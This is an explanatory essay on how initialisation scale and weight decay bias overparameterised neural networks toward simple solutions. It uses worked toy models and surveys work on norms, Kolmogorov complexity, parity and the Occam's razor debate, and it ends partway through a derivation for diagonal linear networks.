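# How initialisation scale and weight decay bias overparameterised neural networks toward simple solutions

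## Training when many solutions fit the data

A large neural network can usually fit its training examples in many ways, and these fits can produce widely different outputs on new examples. Initialisation scale and weight decay both affect which fit training reaches. Initialisation scale is the overall size of the network's weights when training begins, and weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step.

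A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It uses layers of weighted sums to turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each kind of object. Between the layers is a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples with known answers. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The aim is generalisation, which means producing good outputs on examples outside the training set.

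The standard method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss L rises fastest as the weights w change, so each step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the same kind of step but computes the gradient from a small random batch of examples. As η goes to zero, the steps approach a smooth path called gradient flow, which obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w). Most of the theory concerns gradient flow because it can be analysed with differential equations. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) notes that far fewer works treat the discrete steps used in practice.

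### Why the data do not settle the weights

Each training example gives one equation per network output for the weights to satisfy. With N examples, q outputs and D weights, there are qN equations in D unknowns. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) calls the problem overparameterised when D is larger than qN. If the network is flexible enough to have exact solutions, they should form a surface of D − qN dimensions. For example, a million weights and 50,000 single-output examples would leave a surface of 950,000 dimensions. Every point on this surface interpolates the data, meaning it fits every example with zero error.

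A network's weights can fit the training data perfectly and still do badly on new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a standard set of images with random labels. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. If a network can fit any labels on a set of images, then some setting of its weights gives the right labels on half of them and wrong labels on the rest. This setting would get a perfect training score if the first half were the training set. Training on real labels does not usually end at such a setting. Zhang's group also switched off weight decay and two other common safeguards against overfitting, and test accuracy fell only slightly.

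The loss is zero at all of these fits, so where training ends must depend on where it starts and how the algorithm updates the weights. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) calls this implicit bias, because the algorithm favours some of the solutions that minimise the loss even though no term in the loss does. A penalty on large weights, by comparison, is an explicit preference. Both can lead to the same solution, as a very small model shows.

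### Three weights and one data point

A linear model with three weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. If its only training example has input x = (1, 1, 1) and answer y = 3, any three weights that add up to 3 fit it perfectly, so these solutions form a plane. The minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, is w = (1, 1, 1).

Gradient flow on the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3)² adds the same amount to each weight until the sum reaches 3, because all three components of the gradient equal w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3. The differences between the weights therefore stay the same throughout training. Starting from (4, −2, 0), whose sum is 2, gradient flow adds a third to each weight and ends at about (4.33, −1.67, 0.33). If the starting weights are multiplied by an initialisation scale of α = 0.1, it goes from (0.4, −0.2, 0) to about (1.33, 0.73, 0.93), which is much closer to the minimum-norm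 solution, (1, 1, 1). Starting from (0, 0, 0), it would reach that solution exactly.

The starting weights can be split into two parts. The first is their average repeated three times, (0.67, 0.67, 0.67). The second is the remainder, (3.33, −2.67, −0.67), which adds up to zero and so has no effect on the output for the training example. Training changes only the average, so the final weights differ from (1, 1, 1) by this remainder. Starting weights ten times smaller have a remainder ten times smaller.

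Weight decay acts on the leftover directly. Add (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights to the loss, and gradient flow becomes

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw

The data still do not affect the leftover, so only the last term acts on it, and it shrinks as exp(−λt). The average settles at 3/(3 + λ), a little under 1, because the penalty keeps pulling it toward zero while the data pull it toward 1. With λ = 0.01, the weights each approach 0.997, whatever their starting values.

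| Start | Weight decay | Final weights | Sum of squares | Output for (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2, 0) | none | (4.33, −1.67, 0.33) | 21.67 | 7.00 |
| (0.4, −0.2, 0) | none | (1.33, 0.73, 0.93) | 3.19 | 3.40 |
| (0, 0, 0) | none | (1, 1, 1) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| (4, −2, 0) | λ = 0.01 | (0.997, 0.997, 0.997) | 2.98 | 2.99 |

The last column gives each model's output for a new input. If the true rule is addition, the correct output is 3, and the model trained from a large initialisation without weight decay is badly wrong despite its perfect training score.

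Weight decay shrinks the leftover slowly, though. After two units of time, the run with λ = 0.01 already outputs about 2.99 on the training example, but 98% of the leftover remains. Shrinking it tenfold takes about 230 units. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trained this three-weight model with weight decay from four starting points. Each run first reached the plane of perfect fits, then moved along it straight towards (1, 1, 1). Musat treats this as a toy case of grokking, in which a model starts to perform well on test data long after it has fitted the training data.

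In 1991 Krogh and Hertz analysed weight decay in linear models of any size in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. They described the perfect fits as a valley in the error surface and observed that the training set gives no basis for choosing among them. Without decay, the component of the weights along the valley stays constant during training. With decay it shrinks as exp(−λt), so an infinitesimal λ leads to the smallest-norm fit. They added that this fit is the best on average if the true weights are equally likely to lie on either side of zero in the directions the data don't determine, because zero is then the safest guess in those directions.

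### Two weights multiplied together

Real networks have several layers, whose weights multiply together. The smallest example is the product model, which has one weight in each of two layers, a and b, an output of abx and a loss of (abx − y)². Doubling both weights quadruples the output. More generally, a network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power L. An L-layer ReLU network is homogeneous if it has no biases (constants added inside each layer), because multiplying a ReLU's input by c multiplies its output by c. The three-weight model has L = 1 and the product model has L = 2.

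In a network that is homogeneous of degree L, multiplying the initial weights by α multiplies the initial output by α to the power L. Layers also allow different weights to produce the same function. In the two-layer model f(x) = abx, for example, doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged, so the perfect fits to a single data point (x, y) lie on the curve ab = y/x.

Gradient flow on this model obeys

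da/dt = −2x(abx − y)b  and  db/dt = −2x(abx − y)a

Multiply the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b. The right-hand sides are now equal, so a² and b² always change at the same rate and their difference never changes. The imbalance a² − b² is to this model what the leftover was to the linear one: a number fixed at the start that the data cannot alter. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, show that it determines the final norm. If training ends at a product ab = p, then

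a² + b² = √((a² − b²)² + 4p²)

which is smallest when the two weights have equal size. They illustrate the model with x = y = 1 and a start at (1, 6), where the imbalance is −35. The formula puts the end of gradient flow near (0.17, 5.92), with a sum of squares of about 35, against 2 for the minimum-norm solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1). From a start ten times smaller, (0.1, 0.6), the imbalance is only −0.35 and the flow ends near (0.92, 1.09), with a sum of squares of 2.03.

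With weight decay, each weight also shrinks at rate λ. The terms from the data cancel as before, and the imbalance falls as exp(−2λt). Das and colleagues prove matching results for linear networks of any depth. Each pair of neighbouring layers has its own imbalance, which is conserved without weight decay, and weight decay shrinks all of these imbalances at the same rate.

In both models, weight decay for a time t reduces the leftover as much as multiplying the initial weights by α = exp(−λt) would have. At λ = 0.01, it again takes about 230 units of time to match a start ten times smaller. Without weight decay, a small start leaves little leftover, but that amount remains however long training runs. Weight decay removes the leftover from any start if training runs long enough, but it makes the fit slightly imperfect. Zero is the ideal start in the linear model, but in the product model the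 gradient at a = b = 0 is zero although the loss is not at its minimum. A run that starts exactly there never moves, and one that starts very close to it moves slowly at first.

The conservation law is exact only for gradient flow. Das and colleagues ran 20 steps of gradient descent from (1, 6) and found that the imbalance stayed near −35 at a learning rate of 0.01 but moved to about −3 at 0.04. Large steps can thus reduce the imbalance, as weight decay does.

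### The penalty and the decay in AdamW

So far weight decay has meant a penalty in the loss, usually called an L2 penalty. Its gradient is λw, which turns the update of gradient descent into

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∇L(w)

Weight decay can be applied by adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, or by shrinking the weights directly at each step. For plain SGD the two methods are equivalent. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that they differ for Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty is in the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients decay less. For example, if two weights are equally large but one has gradients around 10 and the other around 0.1, the first decays about a hundredth as much as the second.

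*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2019) proposed shrinking the weights separately from Adam's rescaled gradient step, so that every weight loses the same fraction per step. Adam with this decoupled weight decay is called AdamW. Adding an L2 penalty to Adam's loss cannot reproduce this uniform shrinking, whatever the penalty's strength. In the paper's image-recognition experiments, AdamW's test error was 15% lower, in relative terms, than that of Adam with the penalty. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) also includes SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients, among the methods for which weight decay and an L2 penalty are not equivalent.

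Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, studied AdamW with gradients computed on the full training set. Under mild conditions on Adam's settings, they proved that if AdamW converges, it reaches a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for minimising the original loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value. This limits the largest weight, whereas the L2 penalty acts on the sum of squares. The limit is loose when λ is small. At λ = 0.1 it is 10, and both (4.33, −1.67, 0.33) and (1, 1, 1) lie well inside it with zero loss, so the theorem does not determine which perfect fit AdamW reaches. Results about minimum-norm solutions under an L2 penalty need a separate argument before they apply to AdamW, the usual choice for large language models.

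### From small norms to generalisation

Researchers study the norm because of an argument that training finds small-norm solutions, that small-norm solutions are simple, and that simple solutions generalise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a review, reports a common belief that implicit bias is a main ingredient of generalisation. The argument about norms is the most familiar explanation of how implicit bias would help networks generalise.

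Krogh and Hertz argued that in a nonlinear network, where the valley of perfect fits is curved and there may be several valleys, a small weight decay still leads to the smallest-norm point of whichever valley training has found. They conceded that nobody can prove this is the best strategy in general, but they thought it sensible because that point is, loosely, the least complex solution, "the one that Ockham would probably have chosen". In their experiment, a network that learned to pronounce English words had lower test error with weight decay. However, the network had about 8,400 weights, and even the smallest training set, 400 words with 26 outputs to match each time, set more equations than that. The experiment is therefore evidence that decay helps, but it hardly tests how decay chooses among perfect fits.

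For linear regression with squared loss, gradient descent provably finds the minimum-norm fit, but the three-weight model shows that it must start at zero to do so. Much less is known about ReLU networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a full description for models with one or two neurons, on data of sufficiently high dimension. The choice of loss also matters. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss or the related cross-entropy loss, both of which keep falling as correct outputs grow more extreme. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that when the model can classify the data perfectly, the weights must therefore grow without limit, so the only question is which direction they grow in.

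The link between small norm and simplicity depends on whether "simple" means, for example, having few nonzero weights or being computable by a short program. In the product model, all the fits compute the same function, but their sums of squares range from 2 upward without limit. The norm of a particular set of weights may therefore reflect nothing more than how evenly weight size is distributed across the layers.

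Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the case for linking simplicity to generalisation draws its persuasiveness from an older argument. Classical learning theory proves that if training can only return functions from a sufficiently limited class, training error is a reliable guide to test error. This theorem concerns the class, and gives no reason to expect a simple function picked from an enormous class to predict well. They know of no comparable theorem that does. Preferring simple functions is therefore a substantive assumption about the problem. The assumption held in the three-weight model because the true rule was addition. Had the rule been "three times the first input", the right output for (2, 1, 0) would have been 6, and the large initialisation's output of 7 would have been closer than the minimum-norm solution's 3.

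## What "simple" means, and whether small weights imply it

In the three-weight model, the weights (3, 0, 0) give the rule "three times the first input" and fit the training example as well as the minimum-norm solution (1, 1, 1). Their sum of squares is 9 instead of 3, so they are more complex by norm, but they are simpler by number of nonzero weights because two of them are zero. Testing the claim that small-norm solutions are simple therefore requires a definition of "simple", and the literature uses several.

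### Six measures that can disagree

| Measure | What it counts | Property of |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | The sum of the squared weights | The weights |
| Sparsity | The weights that are not zero | The weights |
| Rank | The independent directions that a weight matrix lets through | The weights |
| Effective units | The neurons left after merging those that respond to the same feature | The weights |
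| Kinks | The points where the output's slope changes | The function |
| Description length | The length of the shortest program or formula for the function | The function |

A low number means "simple" in every row, but a solution can be low on one measure and high on another. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix of ones is simpler by rank than the 3 × 3 identity matrix. It has rank 1, because each of its outputs is the sum of the inputs, while the identity has rank 3. But the identity is simpler by sparsity and norm, because it has three nonzero entries instead of nine and its squared entries sum to 3 instead of 9.

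The number of effective units can also differ from the number of kinks. A hundred ReLU neurons without biases whose incoming weights all point the same way can be replaced by one neuron, so they count as one effective unit. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) needs two effective units, but it equals x, which has no kinks. A zigzag with 1,000 evenly spaced kinks can have a shorter program than a curve with ten kinks at random positions, because the zigzag's program only has to repeat one tooth, while the curve's must list every position.

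The most general description length is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f in some fixed programming language. No algorithm can compute K(f) for every f, so experiments use stand-ins. A common one is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string repeats earlier patterns. For Boolean functions, which turn a string of bits into a single bit, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews work in which several such measures correlate well. These measures include the number of operations in the function's logical expression and an estimate of how dense its decision boundaries are. The correlation has exceptions, including parity, which matters below.

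### From the weights to the function

A network's predictions depend on the function it computes, and weights with very different norms can compute the same function, as in the product model. The usual way to turn a measure of weights into a measure of functions is to take the measure's smallest value over all weights that compute the function. For the product model with slope p = ab, the smallest value of the squared norm a² + b² is 2|p|.

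The kind of simplicity that small weights imply depends on the architecture. Suppose a linear model has three inputs with slopes p₁, p₂ and p₃, and its only training example is x = (2, 1, 1) with answer 6. If each slope is a single weight, the squared norm of the weights is p₁² + p₂² + p₃², and the exact fit with the smallest squared norm is (2, 1, 1). If each slope is instead a product of two weights, the smallest squared norm that gives those slopes is 2(|p₁| + |p₂| + |p₃|). This is 6 for the slopes (3, 0, 0) and 8 for (2, 1, 1), so the penalty favours the sparse fit. Both models can compute the same functions and have the same penalty on their weights, but the penalty favours different functions in each. In other architectures, it penalises kinks or favours low rank.

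### Norm relative to the margin

Classifiers pose a further problem because a two-class classifier decides by the sign of its output. In a homogeneous network of degree L, multiplying all weights by a positive number leaves every sign unchanged. The network can therefore make the same decisions at any norm, however small, so the raw norm carries no information about them.

The remedy is to measure the norm relative to how clearly the network separates the training examples. If the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1, the margin is the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ) over the training set. It is positive when the network classifies every example correctly. Dividing it by ‖w‖ to the power L gives a normalised margin, which rescaling does not affect:

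γ = minᵢ yᵢf(xᵢ) / ‖w‖ᴸ

One can equally rescale every classifier to a margin of 1 and compare the norms. For example, let the training points be (1, 1), labelled +1, and (−1, −1), labelled −1. The linear classifier with weights (0.5, 0) has a sum of squared weights of 0.25 and a margin of 0.5, while the one with weights (1, 1) has a sum of 2 and a margin of 2. Rescaled to a margin of 1, they become (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), with sums of 1 and 0.5, so the second classifier now has the smaller norm. In regression, the targets fix the scale of the output, so one can compare the norms of exact fits directly.

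Raw weight norm also predicts generalisation poorly in practice. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on small photographs with 27 combinations of training settings. Networks with larger norms tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, the opposite of what "small norm generalises" would suggest. Zhang, Li and colleagues propose a measure based on the function the network computes, which they call "effective degree". They move in a straight line from one input to another, fit a polynomial to the network's outputs along the way, and add up the polynomial's degrees, weighted by the size of their coefficients. Effective degree predicted the gap better than the other measures they compared.

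They also followed a network through grokking on division modulo 97. The effective degree rose while the network memorised its training data, peaked near the point where validation loss dropped, and then fell, while the raw norm rose throughout. These results are evidence against raw norm as a measure of simplicity, but they leave the normalised version largely untested. ResNet18 also contains normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights just before them, so part of its norm has no effect on its outputs.

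### Small norms and short programs

The strongest result in favour of "small norm means simple" is a theorem about looped transformers in Musat (2026), *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. A transformer is the type of network behind large language models, and a looped one applies the same block of layers repeatedly. In Musat's version, the memory grows by one position at each pass, so the network can run any program that a computer can. The weights have constant precision, meaning that each is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ and none exceeds a fixed maximum.

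Let θ stand for the network's weights and S for the sum of their squares divided by δ². In the version of November 2026, the theorem states that for every function f from strings to strings that some program computes on all inputs,

smallest S of any network computing f ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The same holds if another power p ≥ 1 replaces the square in both the sum and δ².

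To prove this, Musat first bounds the number of nonzero weights, N. Each is at least δ in size, so N is at most S. Musat then turns the network into a program by combining a fixed-length simulator with a compressed list of the weights. Once neurons that receive no nonzero weight are removed, at most about N neurons remain, so log₂ N bits are enough to record the position of each nonzero weight. Recording the values adds a number of bits proportional to S. The program is therefore at most about S log₂ S bits long, so a function without a short program cannot have a small norm.

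The opposite direction starts from the shortest program for f, which is n bits long. Musat stores this program in the positions of the nonzero entries of a b × b matrix whose entries are all 0 or δ. There are at least (b²/k)ᵏ ways to place k nonzero entries in such a matrix, so each nonzero entry can carry about log₂(b²/k) bits. With a suitable b, this approaches log₂ n for long programs, so about n/log₂ n nonzero entries hold the whole program. A small circuit reads the program back by moving a row pointer and a column pointer through the matrix. Another part of the network, whose size does not depend on f, then runs the program.

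The two estimates agree only for extremely long programs. For a million-bit program, n/log₂ n is about 50,000, but a matrix built exactly as in the proof would have about 375,000 nonzero entries. A better choice of matrix would reduce the difference, but the theorem gives no figure for any particular network.

Fixed precision is essential to it, because a real-valued weight could hold unlimited information in its digits, and its size would have little to do with how much it stores. Fixed precision also blocks the rescaling that makes raw norm meaningless for classifiers, since a weight of size δ cannot shrink without becoming zero. Looping is essential too, because a network with a fixed number of steps cannot run arbitrary programs. Ordinary transformers have a fixed number of layers, although one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers also works in a kind of loop.

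A larger limitation is that the theorem describes the network with the smallest possible norm and leaves open whether gradient descent gets anywhere near it. Since no algorithm can compute K(f) in general, no training method can find the smallest norm for every function. Musat also proves that minimising the loss plus a norm penalty gives nearly the best possible compression of the training data, but only at the global minimum and with the right penalty strength. That strength depends on the length of the best compressed description, which nobody knows beforehand.

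Some evidence suggests that this gap matters. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2026) designed a training objective for transformers that directly rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

The theorem also does not extend to the whole posterior, the Bayesian probability distribution over weights after seeing the data. Musat considered ever larger looped networks with independently drawn random weights. Depending on the distribution of the weights, either small-norm networks become vanishingly rare or almost all the networks never output anything. A prior that favours small individual weights is therefore unlikely to be equivalent to one that favours short programs, although Musat settles only part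 of this question.

### Circuits and logical formulas

Networks without loops need a different notion of description length. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) uses circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to approximate a function to within an error ε. Circuit size and program length differ most for a short program that runs for a long time, because a circuit needs separate gates for every step.

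Jacot studies residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The complexity measure R(θ) is roughly the sum of the absolute weights, each multiplied by how strongly it affects the output. One can delete all but about R²/ε² connections without changing the output by more than ε, so a network with small R can be reduced to a few connections and converted into a small circuit. Jacot also builds ResNets with small R from small circuits, so a bound on either R or circuit size gives a bound on the other.

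Jacot's limits are looser than Musat's. Converting a circuit to a ResNet and back can square its size, so minimising R guarantees only a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, the guarantee allows one with a million. R also depends on smoothness as well as circuit size. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a tiny circuit, but Jacot's norm does not cover it because it is discontinuous. Weight decay also shrinks the plain sum of squared weights rather than R, and Jacot leaves a proof that gradient descent minimises such a measure to future work.

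An exact match between norm and description length exists in a much smaller setting. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford thesis, studies two-layer ReLU networks on Boolean inputs whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron acts as an AND of some inputs or their negations, and the output layer takes the OR of the neurons. Logicians call such a formula a disjunctive normal form, or DNF. "Exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true", for example, becomes

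(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂)

Variables appear four times in this formula, and the matching network has four nonzero weights in its first layer. In general, the smallest first-layer norm of a network that computes a function equals the length of the shortest DNF for the function or its negation.

Minimising the norm favours functions with short descriptions in the language of the architecture, so the same function can be simple for one architecture and complex for another. Parity is an example. The parity of k bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, which takes a line of code to compute. Its shortest DNF mentions variables k·2ᵏ⁻¹ times, because it must list every combination with an odd number of 1s. For seven bits that makes 448 mentions, the maximum for any function of seven bits under this measure. Parity is therefore simple for Musat's looped transformer and as complex as possible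 for Mingard's two-layer network.

### Simple solutions need simple targets

Mingard trained these networks on parities of one to seven bits, always with seven inputs and so 128 possible examples. Gradient descent does not work directly on weights restricted to −1, 0 and 1, so Mingard proposed random changes to the weights and accepted or rejected them according to the loss and, with weight decay, the norm. Weight decay improved test accuracy for parities of up to four bits. For four bits, the network found the shortest DNF, which has eight clauses. For six and seven bits, training without weight decay never did better than chance, and weight decay could not compensate for the length of the formulas.

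On seven-bit parity, more training data made test accuracy worse, probably because changing any one bit flips the answer. The neighbours of an unseen input therefore all have the opposite label, and a learner biased toward short formulas tends to copy their label. The more of these neighbours the training set contains, the more confidently the learner gets the unseen input wrong.

Mingard also varied the preference for simplicity directly, by discarding every function whose Lempel-Ziv complexity exceeded a limit. Test error was lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the target, the function that generated the labels. With a lower limit, the learners usually could not fit the 100 training examples.

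No-free-lunch theorems show that examples alone give no reason to prefer one prediction for an unseen case over another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions from the integers 0 to 18 to the same integers. Suppose a learner has seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must guess f(0). Among the functions that fit these examples, each possible value of f(0) occurs equally often. For instance, f(x) = x gives 0, while f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19, gives 9. Past success with simple rules does not justify choosing the simpler function, because generalising from old problems to a new one requires the same kind of guess.

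A simple rule can also match the training data and then fail when conditions change. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes learning as a search for the shortest total description of the labels. That description includes a fixed number of bits to write down the model, plus extra bits for each example the model predicts poorly. Say that a shortcut takes 100 bits to write down and 0.5 extra bits per example, while the true rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.1 extra bits per example. The shortcut then gives the shorter description up to 2,250 examples, and the true rule gives the shorter one beyond that.

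They tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits, training networks to tell whether a digit was smaller or greater than five. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and with more data the networks relied less on it and more on the digit's shape. In another setting, the unreliable clue was a set of many different watermarks, which took more bits to learn than the shapes did. The preference for simplicity kept networks relying on the shapes when data were limited, but with more data they shifted towards the watermarks. The networks chose clues in the same order as the best compressor would. Whether a preference for simplicity helped or harmed them depended on which clue was reliable.

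### The dispute over Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts. Sterkenburg and colleagues examine how researchers use it to explain benign interpolation, the good generalisation of networks that fit their training data perfectly. Researchers first identify a property that training favours, such as low norm, then call it simplicity and infer that it is good for generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this inference as an assumption, because they know of no counterpart for individual functions to the classical theorem about limited classes of functions.

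The classical theorem depends on the size of the class, not on how simple each function looks. A small class can consist entirely of complicated functions, and a short formula does not make a class small. For example, the curves sin(ax) have a single adjustable number, a, but a suitable choice of a can make them fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points. The simplicity of an individual function also depends on the language used to describe it, since the same function can be short in one encoding and long in another. A defender of low norm therefore has to explain why functions with low norm *in a particular parametrisation* should predict well.

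Musat derives what appears to be the missing theorem. With high probability, every looped network that fits n training examples perfectly and halts on all other inputs has an error rate below roughly (S log₂ S)/n, plus smaller terms. Ignoring the smaller terms, a network with S = 1,000 that fits 100,000 examples would have an error rate below about 10%. With S = 10,000 and the same number of examples, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

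Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss similar bounds based on compression and argue that they still rely on the assumption. Such a bound is useful only if a compressible function fits the data, and whether one does depends on the learning problem. This seems right, but the bound also makes the assumption more definite, since it now requires a network with a small S that fits a large sample. The theorem does not guarantee that such a network exists for a given task, but if one does, the bound applies without a separate assumption that the world is simple.

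One reply to the philosophers is that the world *is* simple, or that inquirers have to treat it as if it were. The philosophers find this claim too strong at such a general level. If the success of machine learning is the evidence for the claim, the claim cannot also explain that success.

A more modest reply is that the way people make datasets may leave simple patterns for a network to find. Scientists and engineers choose what to record, sort it into categories and put it into standard formats. The explanation is plausible for a curated set of labelled photographs, but less so for text from the internet, which people organise far less before training.

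The reply with the most specific evidence is that simplicity should be defended one domain at a time rather than as a general principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that natural images have distinctive statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found the simplicity bias of ReLU networks nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for other tasks, such as learning from tabular data. On this view, a preference for low norm must be justified separately for each kind of data.

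Ebtekar and colleagues, however, defend simplicity as a general principle. They start from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every program consistent with the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, they measure length relative to all the information the learner already has, so that a "short" program is one the learner could easily reach. They prove that another method can predict better only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. No computer can run their ideal method, and they call the evidence that current AI systems approximate it preliminary.

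In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg doubts that this theory can explain deep learning. He argues that every learning method must make restrictive assumptions, and that the useful question is which kinds of data those assumptions suit. He sees no reason to exempt the biases of neural networks.

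## How the size of the initial weights chooses the solution

In the three-weight model, smaller initial weights brought gradient flow closer to the minimum-norm solution because less of them remained in the final weights. In a network with several layers, the initial scale also affects whether the network's features change during training. In the best-understood example, training minimises a norm of the final function, and the initial scale determines which one.

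### Why large weights keep the features fixed

Close to its starting weights w₀, a smooth network is nearly linear in its weights:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + φ(x) · (w − w₀), with φ(x) = ∇f(w₀, x)

Each entry of φ(x) is the rate at which the output for x changes with one weight, and these entries act as features of x. The tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′), measures how strongly a small gradient step on the example x′ changes the output for x. If the kernel hardly changes during training, the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. In the rich regime, the features change substantially to suit the data.

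Early work found the kernel regime in extremely wide networks. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that scale causes this regime and can produce it at any width.

In a model with two weights and the output (w₊² − w₋²)x, the size of the initial weights determines how much training changes the features. Both weights start at α, so the output is zero, and gradient flow trains them on the single example x = 1, y = 1. One weight grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks, so their product stays at α². The output rises from 0 to 1 whether α is 10 or 0.1, but the features change noticeably only when α is 0.1. With α = 10, the weights go from (10, 10) to about (10.025, 9.975), and the features from (20, −20) to about (20.05, −19.95). With α = 0.1, the weights go from (0.1, 0.1) to about (1.00, 0.01), and the features from (0.2, −0.2)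 to about (2.00, −0.02).

The same holds for any smooth homogeneous network of degree L ≥ 2. Multiplying the weights by α multiplies the gradient of the output by αᴸ⁻¹, so the weights need to move a distance proportional to 1/αᴸ⁻¹ to change the output by a fixed amount. This distance is about 1/αᴸ of their own size, and the features change by a similar fraction. When the weights are large, the network can fit the data with only a tiny change in their direction.

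This argument requires the initial output to stay bounded as α grows. Otherwise the initial output also grows as αᴸ, and training has to undo it. The usual remedy is to pair each neuron with another whose contribution to the output has the opposite sign, so that the two cancel at the start. For a model whose output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant A, Chizat and colleagues proved that the weights move by an amount of order 1/A over a fixed training time, and that the output stays within order 1/A of its linear approximation. With the squared loss and enough weights to fit any labels near the start, both bounds hold however long training runs.

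The kernel regime thus works like the three-weight model, with φ(x) in place of the raw input. Gradient flow finds the fit that needs the smallest change in the weights. This fit minimises a norm that depends on the features fixed by the random initialisation.

Chizat and colleagues found that a large initial scale usually hurts test performance. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each, labelled by a network with three neurons. Test loss rose with the initial scale until it levelled off at the loss of the linear approximation. They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and raised the output multiplier to ten million. With this multiplier, a widened VGG-11 network scored 61.7% on test images, against 89.7% with ordinary training. But its training accuracy was only 61.0%, so much of the gap came from failing to fit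 the training data. The experiment is therefore of little use for learning how scale affects which perfect fit a network reaches, which requires networks that all reach zero training error.

### A network that is linear in its inputs

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the whole transition for a model simple enough to solve. It extends the two-weight model to d inputs, with a pair of weights for each:

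f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, where βᵢ = w₊ᵢ² − w₋ᵢ²

The function is linear in its inputs, with slopes βᵢ = w₊ᵢ² − w₋ᵢ². It is a diagonal linear network, in which each hidden unit connects to a single input and the two layers share their weights. The minus sign allows negative slopes and lets training begin at w₊ᵢ = w₋ᵢ = α, where every slope is zero but the gradient generally isn't.

Their theorem covers gradient flow on the squared loss with fewer examples than inputs. If training reaches a perfect fit, then of all perfect fits it is the one that minimises

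Q_α(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

Nobody put Q_α into the loss, and the proof shows where it comes from. Let rₙ be the error on example n, and take half the sum of squared errors as the loss. Gradient flow then obeys

dw₊ᵢ/dt = −2gᵢw₊ᵢ  and  dw₋ᵢ/dt = +2gᵢw₋ᵢ, where gᵢ = Σₙ rₙxₙᵢ

Each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size, so the solutions are exponentials. If Gᵢ is the integral of gᵢ over the training so far, then w₊ᵢ = α exp(−2Gᵢ) and w₋ᵢ = α exp(2Gᵢ). Squaring and subtracting gives

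βᵢ = 2α² sinh(−4Gᵢ)

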